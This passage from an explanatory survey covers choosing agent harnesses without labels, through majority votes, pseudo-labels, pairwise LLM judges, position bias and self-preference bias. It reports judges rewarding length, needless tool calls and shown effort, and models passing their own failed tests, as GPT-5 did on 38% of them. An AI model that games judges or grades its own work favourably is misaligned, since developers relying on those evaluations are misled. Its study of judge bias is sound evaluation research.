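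The judge's advantage over the vote shrank as the number of candidates grew. Its top choice beat the vote by 13.5 points with two candidates, but there was no clear difference with 14 or 16. A developer who can run only a few rollouts therefore has the most to gain from a judge.

These gains are probably larger than ordinary reruns would give, because Ji and colleagues told the model in each prompt to consider a particular answer option, which changed from prompt to prompt. This made the candidates more varied, and the vote improved on a single candidate by 21 points, whereas Mehta found an improvement of at most 2 points with three runs. In another experiment, Ji and colleagues collected five answers to each of 2,450 medical questions at temperature 0, the setting with the least randomness, and the vote raised accuracy only from 39.9% to 41.1%.

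Letting the agents discuss their answers did not help much either. When five agents on the medical questions could read one another's answers and revise their own, accuracy rose to 42.2%, but the discussion used more than twice as many tokens as the vote. On questions where a correct answer was present but outnumbered, the group still chose the most popular wrong answer 73% of the time.

A model can also read all the attempts and write a new solution instead of choosing one. Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The Majority is not always right*, tested this with eight attempts by a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, at competition mathematics. On the 2025 AIME, an American contest, a single attempt scored 35.7%, the majority vote 45.9%, and the same model reading all eight attempts 44.9%. After training on problems with known answers, the model scored 50.0% when it read the attempts. Its advantage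 over the majority vote was largest when even the most common answer had few votes. Without training on known answers, reading the attempts was no clear improvement on the majority vote, at least for this small model, since it scored higher on only two of the four contests tested.

### When agreement gives clean labels

If agreement predicts correctness well enough, a developer can treat the majority answer as if it came from an answer key. Researchers call such an answer a pseudo-label. Tong and Gong (2026), in *MILES*, a method that builds up a memory of useful reasoning steps, use pseudo-labels to decide which steps to keep. The model attempts each question ten times, and if enough of the attempts agree, the method accepts the majority answer. For GPT-4.1-mini, the accuracy of these labels varied widely:

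| Benchmark | Questions with enough agreement | Pseudo-labels correct | Majority vote correct, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 442 of 500 | 96.8% | 89.2% |
| AIME 2024 | 18 of 30 | 94.4% | 59.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 17 of 30 | 76.5% | 53.7% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 159 of 198 | 79.9% | 72.0% |
| MMLU-Pro Physics | 181 of 200 | 88.4% | 83.0% |
| MMLU-Pro Engineering | 165 of 200 | 83.0% | 72.3% |

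The labels were most accurate on MATH-500, where the model was usually right and an answer can be almost any number or expression, so mistaken runs can give many different answers. The science, physics and engineering questions are multiple-choice, with only a few wrong options, so mistaken runs are more likely to agree. That may be why about one label in five was wrong on GPQA-Diamond. The difference between the two AIME years comes from very few questions, with one wrong label in 18 in one year and four in 17 in the other. The method still needed some labeled data, because Tong and Gong set the required level of agreement using the model's accuracy on a small validation set.

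Wrong labels do not always reduce accuracy much. When Tong and Gong repeated the AIME 2025 experiment without the wrongly labelled questions in the training data, accuracy hardly changed, at 60.0% compared with 60.3%. The method learns from single reasoning steps, and a solution with a wrong final answer can still contain good ones. However, only four labels were wrong, so the test could not have shown much about their effect.

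In a larger comparison, *Better, Faster* (Zhong, Ding and colleagues, 2026) trained three Qwen2.5 models on their own solutions to medical and school mathematics questions, keeping only solutions whose answer matched a label. One round of the paper's method raised average accuracy from 62.5% to 69.2% when the labels were true answers, and to 68.6%, about nine-tenths of that gain, when each label was the majority answer from several attempts. A simpler training method kept about four-fifths of its gain when majority answers replaced true ones. Other methods use the majority answer as a reward in reinforcement learning, where the labels change as the model's answers change.

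On tasks that the agent already solves nearly every time, the runs agree and the pseudo-label is usually right, but most harness changes will make no difference there. Runs disagree more often on the tasks that could reveal a difference between two harnesses, so those tasks get no label or an unreliable one. Zhong and colleagues found a similar imbalance even with true answers, since most of the correct solutions their models produced were for easy questions. When a task has no trustworthy label, the disagreement between runs may still be useful. Pan, Liu and colleagues, for example, use it to look for faults in the harness.

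### Why a more consistent configuration may not be more accurate

A developer without an answer key might be tempted to run each harness several times and keep the one whose runs agree most. For tasks with short answers, it is possible to work out exactly how this can go wrong. On a given task, let $s$ be the share of runs that give the most common answer and $p$ the share that give the correct one. If the correct answer is the most common, then $s=p$, and agreement equals accuracy. If a wrong answer is the most common, $s$ is larger than $p$. Given enough runs, the average agreement of harness $h$ is therefore

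$$\bar s(h) = \bar U(h) + b(h),$$

where $\bar U(h)$ is its accuracy and $b(h)$ is the average of $s-p$ over all tasks. Only tasks on which a wrong answer is the most common add anything to $b(h)$. This is the same kind of error term as in the condition for choosing the better of two harnesses, so agreement picks the wrong harness whenever the worse one has enough extra agreement on wrong answers.

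Suppose harness A always solves the same 60 of 100 tasks and, on each of the other 40, gives the same wrong answer in every run. Its agreement is 100% and its accuracy is 60%. Harness B is right on 70% of attempts at every task, and its wrong answers vary from run to run, so its agreement and accuracy are both 70%. Choosing by agreement would select A, although B is more accurate on a single attempt and would be right nearly every time with a vote over many attempts.

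Edits to a real harness could easily have this effect. For example, telling a coding agent to start every bug fix in the file named in the bug report would make its runs more alike. When the fault was in another file, this instruction would also make the runs fail in the same way.

In Mehta's data, Gemini was more consistent than Llama but slightly less accurate. Gemini used an average of 3.2 distinct sequences of actions per question, and Llama used 4.2. A small test of the temperature setting shows more clearly that consistency can change without accuracy changing. On 20 questions, lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0 made Claude and Gemini follow the same sequence of actions every time they repeated a question, but their accuracy stayed at 85% and 75% respectively. A developer who compared harnesses by how well repeated runs agree would have to keep such settings identical. Even that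 may not be enough, because the service running the model may not fully apply them. Gemini's runs were almost all identical at first for this reason.

*Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents* (2026) compared six systems on software engineering tasks and likewise found that consistency of behaviour was separable from success rate. It also found that an agent's consistency across different tasks can differ from its consistency on repeated attempts at one task. A harness that makes an agent follow the same routine on every task may therefore produce orderly logs without making the results repeatable or correct.

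## Asking the model which of two runs is better

A developer can't tell from agreement among runs which of two harnesses does better work, but can have the model compare the two harnesses' runs on each task.

### From one comparison to a win rate

A judge normally reads the task and both runs in one prompt. In *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, Li, Ming and colleagues (2026) also list the tools the agent had and include each run's reasoning, tool calls and results. They tell the judge to look first at the final answers, then to search the steps for logical errors, invented facts and misused tools. The judge should prefer the run with the better answer even if the agent reached it by luck. It explains its preference, citing evidence, and ends with a 1 or a 2.

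To compare two fixes for a software bug, *V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the judge model only the bug report and the two patches. This keeps the prompt short, but it doesn't show whether the agent tested its work.

To show how much better one run is, the judge can give a signed score instead of a bare choice, for example from −5 if the first run is much better to +5 if the second is. Singh and colleagues get similar information by having the model rate both runs from 1 to 10 in the same prompt. They treat the gap between the ratings as a sign of its confidence, so a 9–3 result can count six times as much as a 6–5 result.

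To compare harness B with harness A over $k$ tasks, the developer can compute B's win rate,

$$\hat\mu(B,A)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{t=1}^{k} v_t,$$

where $v_t$ is 1 if the judge prefers B's run on task $t$, 0 if it prefers A's, and ½ for a tie. Averaging signed scores can give the opposite answer. If B is slightly better on seven tasks (+1 each) and much worse on three (−4 each), its win rate is 70% but its average score is −0.5. For tasks that simply succeed or fail, the win rate seems safer, because a large margin may only mean that one run looks more polished.

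The treatment of ties matters because two versions of a harness will often both solve a task or both fail it. Let $d_A$ be the share of tasks that only A solves and $d_B$ the share that only B solves. Suppose the judge picks the successful run on those tasks with probability $c$, and picks B's run on all the other tasks with probability $s$. Then B's expected win rate is

$$c\,d_B+(1-c)\,d_A+s\,(1-d_A-d_B).$$

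Suppose B alone solves 12 of 100 tasks, A alone solves 8, and both harnesses get the same result on the other 80. A judge that is always right about the 20 tasks where they differ, but slightly prefers A's style ($s=0.45$), gives B a win rate of 48%, so the developer keeps the worse harness. If the judge called the other 80 tasks ties, B's win rate would be 52%. The prompt that Li and colleagues used doesn't allow ties.

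### Comparing runs instead of scoring them

A model that scores runs one at a time needs a stable scale, so that an 8 means the same thing in two separate calls, but models often lack one. Singh and colleagues describe a programming problem on which a model scored 16 of its own programs separately and gave 12 of them the maximum of 10, although only four were correct. The program it selected was too slow for large inputs. When it compared programs in pairs, it selected a faster, correct one.

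*On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (Buvanesh, Rouissi et al., 2026) shows how a comparison can expose a mistake. GPT-OSS-20B made 128 attempts at a competition problem about finding the smallest product of three positive numbers that satisfied certain equations. It gave the correct answer, 1/576, 45 times. It answered 576 another 67 times, after wrongly assuming that each number was greater than 1. The model gave one of these incorrect solutions 10 out of 10 in 19 of 20 trials when scoring it alone, but a 1 or a 2 in 17 of 20 trials when scoring it alongside three randomly chosen others. In one of those comparisons, the model noticed that the answers differed, checked whether the numbers had to exceed 1, and found the false assumption.

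The comparison helped because another solution gave a different answer. The three other solutions would all share the answer 576 by chance about 14% of the time, which may be why the score stayed higher on three occasions. If both runs in a pair contain the same mistake, there is no difference to expose it, and the judge still picks a winner. A win rate also can't show whether either harness is good enough to use, because a harness that fails every task can win most of its comparisons against another that also fails every task.

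On average, pairwise comparison has done better than separate scoring on short outputs. In one test by Singh and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote eight patches for each of 300 software issues and then chose one. Taking the first patch solved 26.3% of the issues. Choosing the patch with the highest separate score solved 28.3%, and choosing the winner of pairwise comparisons solved 33.3%, or 15 more issues than separate scoring. On a set of 165 programming contest problems, GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy was 66.1% with separate scores and 73.3% with comparisons.

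### Which pairs to compare

Comparing every pair soon requires many judge calls. The table gives the number of calls each design needs for $N$ harnesses, including the current one, on $k$ tasks. Every design also needs at least $Nk$ rollouts.

| Design | Judge calls | With 8 harnesses and 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Separate scoring | $Nk$ | 800 |
| Each new harness against the current one | $(N-1)k$ | 700 |
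| Knockout | $(N-1)k$ | 700 |
| Round-robin (every pair) | $N(N-1)k/2$ | 2,800 |

Comparing each new harness with the current one suits a developer who mainly wants to know whether a change helps. But if two new harnesses both beat the current one, the developer can only compare them indirectly, by their win rates against it.

In a knockout, a single wrong result eliminates a good harness. If the best of eight harnesses has an 80% chance of winning each match, it wins all three rounds only 51% of the time. Extra judges can make each match more reliable. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) uses a knockout to choose among several solutions to one problem. In each match, $m$ judges look at different aspects of the pair and vote, which takes $m$ times as many calls as a single judge would.

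A round-robin gives every harness the same opponents, so one wrong result matters less. It can also reveal a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. A common rule is to choose the harness that beats the most opponents.

*LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (Wu, Verma and colleagues, 2025) gets much of this benefit with fewer calls. Its method compares prompts, the simplest part of a harness. In each round, it picks a prompt that may be the best and another that might beat it, then compares their outputs on a batch of tasks. It occasionally adds a variation of the leading prompt. An earlier method, SPO, compares two prompts per round and discards the loser immediately, so one wrong verdict can eliminate a good prompt.

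Llama-3.3-70B generated the prompts, judged the outputs and did the final evaluation. The prompts it selected without labels had the highest accuracy on 13 of 16 sets of reasoning problems with known answers, compared with SPO and three standard prompting methods. The remaining errors depended heavily on the judge. When two prompts led to different answers and one was correct, Llama picked the correct one 89% of the time on an object-tracking task, but only 59% on a geometry task.

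Wu and colleagues tested how this affected selection, using 20 prompts whose true accuracy they knew. A perfect judge found the best prompt within four rounds. The prompt Llama chose rose to second place on the object-tracking task but stayed between sixth and eighth on the geometry task. When two prompts gave the same answer, the judge chose by the quality of the reasoning, so style could also influence the ranking. On open-ended questions, where a judge has more to compare than a single answer, pairwise comparison found a better prompt than separate scoring in seven of eight tests.

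Researchers disagree about which pairs of solutions are most useful to compare when choosing among many solutions to one problem. Singh and colleagues mostly pair solutions with similar scores, where the ranking is least certain. With 16 solutions per problem, they used 48 comparisons instead of the 120 needed to compare every pair. They solved 76.3% of 131 programming problems, compared with 72.5% for random pairs, a difference of only five problems. Buvanesh and colleagues found that similar solutions are harder to compare and give less consistent rankings. Their method scores solutions together in random groups of four. It matched the accuracy of Singh and colleagues' method on the same 131 problems and beat it on mathematics and puzzles.

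### Position bias

A judge may favour a run because of where it appears in the prompt. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested two small OpenAI models on 29 questions. GPT-4o-mini chose the response shown first in most of its verdicts on 21 questions. GPT-4.1-mini did so on 17, which could easily be chance. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) reports that other models favour the last position, so a developer can't assume which position a judge will favour. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that the bias is strongest when the two responses are close in quality, as runs from two versions of one harness often will be.

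Always showing the runs in the same order can shift every score in one direction. Suppose the judge adds 0.3 to the score of whichever run comes second, and the developer accepts any new harness that averages above zero against the current one. If the new harness's run always comes second, the developer could accept a harness that is slightly worse than the current one.

| True average score of the new harness | Measured, always shown second | Measured, always shown first | Measured, half in each order |
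|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | +0.1 | −0.5 | −0.2 |
| −0.1 | +0.2 | −0.4 | −0.1 |
| 0.0 | +0.3 | −0.3 | 0.0 |
| +0.1 | +0.4 | −0.2 | +0.1 |

If the new harness always comes second, the developer accepts all four, including two that make the agent worse. If it always comes first, the developer rejects all four, including the real improvement. Choosing the highest score would still find the best of the four, because the bias shifts every score by the same amount. But if the bias is stronger for close pairs, the score shifts more for a harness that barely changes the agent's work than for one that changes it a lot, and the ranking of the four could also be wrong.

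Judging every pair in both orders cancels a constant position bias, because the bias favors each run once, but it doubles the number of calls. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends recording a tie when the two verdicts conflict. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) supports this rule. When swapping the order changed a judge's preference, the judge's first verdict matched the reference answer only 47–51% of the time, which is about chance.

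Randomizing the order of the two runs for each task needs no extra calls. With a bias of 0.3 and 100 tasks, the remaining error is typically about 0.03. Using each order for exactly half the tasks removes this error if the bias is constant. A developer who must keep a fixed order can estimate the bias by comparing two sets of runs from the current harness. The true difference between the two sets is zero on average, so any consistent preference comes from position.

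A statistical model can also estimate the bias. In the Bradley–Terry model, each competitor has a strength $\theta$, and the difference in strength determines the odds of winning. *DIAL* (2026) describes versions with an extra term for order, which in a simple form gives

$$\log\frac{P(A\text{ wins})}{P(B\text{ wins})}=\theta_A-\theta_B+\gamma x,$$

where $x$ is 1 if A comes first and −1 if it comes second, and $\gamma$ is the advantage of coming first. If A always comes first, $x$ never changes, and the data can't separate A's strength from the advantage of its position.

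None of these remedies helps when the judge picks the worse run in both orders. Even on pairs where the order didn't change the verdict, the four judges in *Will the Judge Flip?* matched the reference only 60–69% of the time.

### The gap between the best run and the chosen run

Li and colleagues measured how well agents choose among their own full runs. Their benchmark, General AgentBench, has 496 tasks in search, coding, reasoning over long documents, and tool use. The agent always has access to all 301 tools from every domain. Five models attempted each task up to four times. In pairwise choice, the model compared the first two runs, then compared the winner with the next run, and so on. The table averages the results over the five models.

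| Domain | One run | Pairwise choice | Separate scoring | Majority vote | Best of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 19.1% | 24.2% | 21.3% | 25.1% | 29.7% |
| Coding | 16.8% | 25.2% | 27.5% | 26.3% | 30.0% |
| Reasoning | 38.0% | 42.7% | 52.0% | 50.1% | 58.7% |
| Tool use | 52.3% | 52.2% | 58.5% | 59.2% | 66.4% |
| Average | 31.6% | 36.1% | 39.8% | 40.2% | 46.2% |

The "best of four" score is what a perfect chooser would get, succeeding whenever at least one of the four runs did. Li and colleagues call the difference between this score and what the agents achieve the verification gap. Pairwise choice gained 4.5 percentage points over a single run, about a third of the 14.6 points available, but gained nothing in tool use. DeepSeek-V3.2's tool-use accuracy fell from 60.1% with one run to 56.0% with four, while its best-of-four score was 80.9%.

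The table's columns for separate scoring and majority voting, which seem to favour those methods, are not fully comparable with the others. For separate scoring, Li and colleagues counted how often the model accepted correct runs, so accepting incorrect runs did not lower its score. In coding and part of the tool-use domain, the majority vote counted official pass or fail results, which a developer without labels doesn't have. In search and reasoning, the model grouped matching answers without seeing the grades, so the vote can be fairly compared with pairwise choice there. The vote did about as well in search and 7 points better in reasoning.

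The majority vote may do better partly because it uses all four runs at once, whereas in a knockout a single pairwise error can eliminate the only correct run. Li and colleagues extended the test to 16 runs for two models in coding and tool use. Pairwise choice improved faster at the larger numbers of runs, but it stayed below the majority vote, and both remained well short of the best available run.

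GPT-5 also judged the runs separately, and it usually scored lower than the agents judging themselves. This is weak evidence that agents judge their own work better, because the measure penalised GPT-5 for rejecting correct runs but gave it no credit for catching incorrect ones. A stricter judge would therefore score lower even if it made fewer errors.

The models in this test date from 2025, but newer ones could gain about as much from better selection. Buvanesh and colleagues report that on Terminal-Bench 4, a set of command-line tasks, the best of five attempts beats a single attempt by 13.0 percentage points for GPT-6 Astra and 20.9 for Claude Fable 5.1.

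### Why full trajectories are hard to compare

Agent runs contain more misleading detail than short answers do. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduces Plan-RewardBench, a benchmark of 1,171 pairs of tool-using trajectories, to measure how well judges handle this detail. The pairs cover planning, recovery from errors, refusal of unsafe requests, and tasks where the available tools don't help. The judge sees the tool descriptions, the conversation, and both full trajectories, and compares each pair in both orders.

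The best judge, Qwen-Plus, chose the better trajectory 70.0% of the time. Accuracy varied greatly by type of task. GPT-5 was right on 84.8% of the pairs about safety refusals but only 45.8% of those about difficult multi-turn planning, slightly worse than guessing. The benchmark is deliberately hard, with many of the worse trajectories resembling the better ones in length and format. A panel of models supplied most of the labels, so some may be wrong, although two people who reviewed 291 of the pairs agreed well with each other.

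Some of the judges' errors would favour particular harness edits. Judges often preferred agents that made unnecessary tool calls over agents that answered directly and correctly. Adding the instruction "always search before answering" could therefore help an agent win comparisons without improving its answers. Judges also rewarded agents for retrying after an error, even when they repeated the failed call unchanged. When the user changed the request partway through a planning task, weak judges tended to reward agents for completing the original plan.

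Accuracy fell as the trajectories got longer, and several judges did worse than guessing when the input exceeded 32,000 tokens. That second result must come from few pairs, since no single trajectory was longer than 30,000 tokens. Judges that compared two trajectories declined more sharply than models that scored each one separately, probably because a pairwise prompt is about twice as long. The advantage that comparison has on short programs and mathematical solutions may therefore not carry over to long agent runs.

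### What repeated judging can and cannot fix

A developer can ask for more verdicts on the same runs and average them. To find out how much this helps, Buvanesh and colleagues looked at pairs of one correct and one incorrect solution. Let $p$ be the probability that the judge ranks the incorrect one at least as high. They split this error into two parts:

$$p=p^2+p(1-p).$$

The first part is the squared bias, and the second is the variance, which is large when the ranking changes from one attempt to the next. If the judge's scores fluctuate but are higher on average for the correct solution, averaging more of them moves $p$ towards 0. If they are higher on average for the incorrect solution, averaging moves $p$ towards 1 and makes the judge more consistently wrong.

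Both cases occurred when Qwen3.5-4B and GPT-OSS-20B judged their own solutions to mathematics, programming and puzzle problems. Doubling the scoring rounds from 10 to 20 cut the variance by 19–28% but changed the squared bias by at most 8%. Buvanesh and colleagues estimate that with unlimited rounds, bias would make up 91–99% of the remaining error. With 128 solutions to choose from, the selected solution's accuracy levelled off an average of 14 points below a perfect chooser's.

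The same pattern appeared when a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, attempted each task in Terminal-Bench 2.1 eight times and compared summaries of its attempts. Its rankings became steadier as it made more comparisons, but the accuracy of its choices levelled off about 9 points below the score it would have got by always choosing the best of the eight attempts.

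## Whether a model favours its own work

Averaging a judge's verdicts doesn't remove its systematic errors. In self-grading, the error people most often expect is that a model will favour its own work. Self-preference bias is the part of that preference that the quality of the work doesn't justify. A strong model that usually votes for its own answers may be right, so a measurement of the bias has to separate justified from unjustified preference.

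### Deserved and undeserved preference

Suppose a model compares its own answers with a second model's, on questions where the better answer is known. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, define the bias as the share of votes the judge gives its own answers minus the share those answers deserve. Let $a$ be the judge's accuracy, meaning the share of comparisons in which its own answer really is better. Let $d$ be its deserved preference, which is how often it votes for its own answer in those comparisons, and $u$ its undeserved preference, which is how often it does so in the rest. Its own answers then receive a share $ad+(1-a)u$ of the votes, and

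$$\text{bias}=ad+(1-a)u-a=(1-a)\,u-a\,(1-d).$$

The term $(1-a)u$ is the share of votes that the judge's answers won but didn't deserve, and $a(1-d)$ is the share they deserved but lost. If $a=0.7$, $d=0.95$ and $u=0.4$, the judge's answer is better in 70 of 100 comparisons, and the judge votes for it in 66.5 of those. The judge also votes for its own answer in 12 of the 30 comparisons where that answer is worse. Its answers therefore get 78.5 votes instead of 70, a bias of 0.085.

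A judge can show bias by this formula without responding to authorship. If it votes at random, $d$ and $u$ are both 0.5, and its bias is +0.2 if its own answers are better 30% of the time and −0.2 if they are better 70% of the time. Looking only at undeserved preference doesn't help, because a random voter would still score 50%. Judges may well be close to guessing on these comparisons, since a model that got a question wrong often can't tell which answer is right.

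### Comparing one wrong answer with another

The early studies did not separate guessing from bias. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) traces the finding that models favour their own work to the 2023 paper on MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, which called this self-enhancement bias. In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported that models better at recognising their own text also favoured it more. Later studies used questions with known answers and counted how often a judge chose its own wrong answer, but those counts still included guesses.

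Roytburg and colleagues added a control for question difficulty. For each question on which the judge's answer was worse than a reference model's, they looked for a third model whose answer was also worse. The judge compared each losing answer with the reference, in both orders. If it voted for its own losing answer more often than for the third model's, the difficulty of the question could not explain the difference. The researchers applied this control to four earlier studies, using 16 models and nine datasets. The table shows six of the results.

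| Judge | Task | Votes for its own worse answer | Excess over another model's worse answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Open-ended requests | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Multiple choice (MMLU) | 53.9% | +2.8 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Multiple choice (MMLU) | 62.0% | +19.3 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Multiple choice (MMLU) | 65.4% | +23.3 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Mathematics (MATH-500) | 21.4% | −3.8 points |
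| GPT-4 | News summaries | 49.2% | −17.8 points |

The smallest Qwen model was apparently guessing, and a study without the control would have counted half of its votes as undeserved preference. On average, the control explained 89.6% of the undeserved preference, but a significant excess remained in 28 of the 54 combinations of judge and dataset. The paper's abstract can be read to mean that these 28 combinations made up 89.6% of the bias, but its results and conclusion support reading 89.6% as the share the control explained.

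The results vary widely, and the average remainder is small because negative results offset positive ones. On MMLU, the excess for the Qwen2.5 models rose with each increase in model size, from 2.8 points at 3 billion parameters to 19.3 at 72 billion. The control removed nearly all of the undeserved preference in mathematics but only about two-thirds of it on a test of truthfulness.

GPT-4's large negative result may have arisen because the matched summaries differed in quality. Its summary and the other model's both lost to the reference, but one could have lost by much less. The other models included Llama-3.1-405B and DeepSeek-V3, which are newer than GPT-4 and may have written better losing summaries. These differences could also hide or exaggerate bias in other results.

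A judge might also vote for its own wrong answer because it makes the same mistake when judging. It would then favour any solution that reached that answer, whoever wrote it. Roytburg and colleagues tested this by keeping only the other models' solutions that reached the same wrong answer as the judge. Across mathematics, code and multiple choice, an excess of 8 to 13 points remained for Llama-3.3-70B and the two largest Qwen models. For the other eight judges it was zero or slightly negative. The first three judges must have favoured their own solutions because of something in the reasoning or wording, beyond the answer itself.

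Telling the judge to reason before voting had no consistent effect. Qwen2.5-14B's excess in mathematics rose from −2.8 to 18.4 points, while Qwen2.5-7B's excess on MMLU fell from 10.3 to −4.8.

### Bias in stronger and newer judges

Precise grading criteria don't reliably prevent the bias either. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), Pombal, Rei and Martins had 12 models judge outputs against one requirement at a time. Some requirements were instructions that a program can check, such as "no commas", and others were hidden tests for 177 programming problems from LiveCodeBench. They divided each judge's false-pass rate on its own outputs by its average false-pass rate on outputs from unrelated models, so a ratio of 1 means no bias.

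On the simple instructions, the ratios ranged from 0.98 to 1.47, and only two were clearly above 1. On the programming problems, they ranged from 0.83 to 20. GPT-5 had the highest ratio. It wrongly passed 38% of the tests that its own programs had failed, but only 1.9% of the tests that unrelated models' programs had failed.

GPT-5 was also the best programmer of the 12, so its mistakes may have been harder to spot. To allow for this, Pombal and colleagues grouped the programs by how accurately all 12 judges had assessed them. GPT-5's ratio was between 7 and 15 in four of the five groups where it had failed tests, but in the easiest of the five it passed none of its own failures. The researchers also compared GPT-5 with three other models, one at a time, using only tests that both models had failed. The ratio was still between 5 and 12. This control resembles the one Roytburg and colleagues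 used and has the same weakness, because one program's mistake can be easier to spot than another's even when both fail the same test.

The two studies conflict less than their headline results suggest. Both found little or no bias in many judges and a large bias in some of the stronger ones, so the average is a poor guide for a developer who plans to use one particular model as the judge.

The bias can also change a benchmark score. On HealthBench, which grades medical conversations against criteria written by people, GPT-5 scored itself 4.6 points higher on a 100-point scale than its general leniency would explain. The reference was a majority vote of five other judges, which may contain errors. Llama and Claude judges showed no clear bias towards themselves on this benchmark.

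Newer models show the effect too. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers without seeing who wrote them. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the average rank from the other seven judges, out of a possible 7. All eight models ranked their own answers higher, by between 0.32 places for Qwen3.8-27B and 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In simulated consultations with patients, the average difference was between 0.53 and 0.62 places.

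Each comparison concerns a single answer, so a model gets no credit here for writing better answers than its rivals. Some of the preference could still be deserved. A model that considers caution essential will probably write cautious answers and also rank them highly, and it might be right to do so. Ansari and colleagues had not finished collecting doctors' assessments, so the results show that models disagree with other judges about their own answers, but not whose judgment is correct.

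### Length, familiarity and recognition

Authorship can affect a verdict through ordinary features of the text, and length is the easiest to measure. In the medical study, doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better, after controlling for author and position in the list. Some of this advantage may be deserved, since longer answers may contain more useful information. But the association is about as large as the models' average preference for their own work, and it applies to every author.

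Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference also varied with output length. On the programming problems, the ratio rose from 0.90 (almost no bias) for the shortest quarter of the judges' own outputs to 5.32 for the longest. It rose only from 0.96 to 1.10 on HealthBench and showed no steady trend on the simple instructions.

A judge may also favour text because it is familiar. Researchers measure familiarity with perplexity, which is low when a model can easily predict a text, as it usually can with its own. If familiarity explained all of the bias, a judge would treat its own text and equally familiar text from other models alike. Among the most familiar quarter of outputs, the ratio was still 1.48 on the programming problems and 1.03 on HealthBench, but 0.94 on the simple instructions. Familiarity therefore doesn't seem to explain all of the bias in programming. The test provides little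 evidence about less familiar text, because few of the judges' own outputs were unfamiliar to them.

Pombal and colleagues then asked nine judges whether they had written each output. On the programming problems, the ratio was 1.88 for a judge's own outputs that it recognised and 0.72 for those it did not. The difference was smaller on HealthBench (1.01 and 0.78) and on the simple instructions (1.16 and 1.09). Recognition may cause the favouritism, but a judge might also be more likely both to claim a program and to pass it when the program looks correct to it.

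Experiments that change only the apparent author give clearer evidence. On a sample of 200 questions, the judges in the medical study favoured their own answers by 1.24 places when they were not told who had written each answer, and by slightly less, 1.15 places, when they were told.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested self-preference without any model-written prose. Ten models each chose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200, and repeated the task 30 times. Their choices were distinctive enough for a simple classifier to identify the source of a selection 51% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. Yet after adjusting for quality and each judge's severity, and excluding two judges whose scores barely varied, the researchers found that judges did not favour their own selections when the source was hidden. This suggests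 that writing style accounts for much of the self-preference seen in blind tests, although choosing story elements is very different from writing code.

Chae and colleagues then labelled selections as the judge's own or as another language model's. The "own" label raised scores by 0.43 on a seven-point scale compared with the other label, whether or not it was true. The effect on overall scores for research proposals was smaller, about 0.2 on a ten-point scale.

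For code, where the work appears in the conversation seems to matter more than a label saying who wrote it. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found that telling a model it had written something had little effect. But a model rated a patch as more correct when the patch appeared in its own earlier turn than when a user presented the same patch in a new conversation. Incorrect patches gained the most. In the new conversation, the ratings separated passing from failing patches almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99 (0.5 is chance). The AUROC fell to 0.92 when the patch was in the model's own earlier turn.

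### When both harnesses use the judge's model

A uniform bonus for authorship cancels when both harnesses run on the judge's own model. To see what remains, split the grading error $b(h)$ for harness $h$ into parts:

$$b(h)=\alpha\,o(h)+\lambda\,\ell(h)+\phi\,f(h)+\delta\,v(h).$$

Here $o(h)$ is 1 if the judge's model produced the runs and 0 if another model did, $\ell(h)$ is their length, $f(h)$ is how familiar their style is to the judge, and $v(h)$ is how much visible effort they contain, such as tool calls and reported checks. Each coefficient is the undeserved credit the judge gives for that feature. The developer's choice depends on $b(B)-b(A)$. When the judge's model produces both sets of runs, $o(A)=o(B)=1$, so the $\alpha$ term cancels, but the other terms remain whenever a change to the harness affects them.

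Suppose the judge gives 5 undeserved points for authorship and 3 for each doubling of length. Harness A solves 62% of tasks and writes reports twice as long as those of harness B, which solves 64%. A scores 62 + 5 + 3 = 70 and B scores 64 + 5 = 69, so the developer picks the worse harness. Both harnesses get the authorship bonus, so the error comes entirely from length.

Harness edits often change these features. A rule can limit message length, while an instruction to double-check everything adds visible effort whether or not the checks find anything. Judges in the Plan-RewardBench study tended to reward unnecessary tool calls. Familiarity can also vary when the model stays the same. A harness that makes the agent fill in a company's report template may produce text that is less familiar to the model than its usual style.

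Favour for authorship may also fail to cancel exactly, because it mostly benefits failures. Suppose the judge accepts every correct run and wrongly accepts a share $u$ of each harness's failures. A harness that solves a share $p$ of its tasks then gets a pass rate of $p+(1-p)u$, and the measured gap between two harnesses is

$$(1-u)(p_A-p_B).$$

With $u=0.38$, GPT-5's rate on its own failed tests, harnesses that solve 64% and 60% of their tasks would score about 78% and 75%. The better harness still scores higher, but the gap shrinks from 4 points to about 2.5, so random variation can more easily hide it. If one harness's failures are more convincing than the other's, $u$ will differ between them and their ranking can reverse.

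The cancellation also depends on showing both runs to the judge in the same way. If the model has just produced harness A's run but sees B's run pasted in by a user, it could give A alone the extra favour that Khullar and colleagues measured. Presenting both runs in a new conversation, with the same label or none, should avoid this.

This argument is an inference, since none of these studies compared two harnesses running the same model. It applies most clearly to pairwise self-preference. Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference bias was stronger in pairwise comparison than when a judge checked requirements separately, but their pairs came from different models, so at most one output in each pair could be the judge's own.

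### When the configurations use different models

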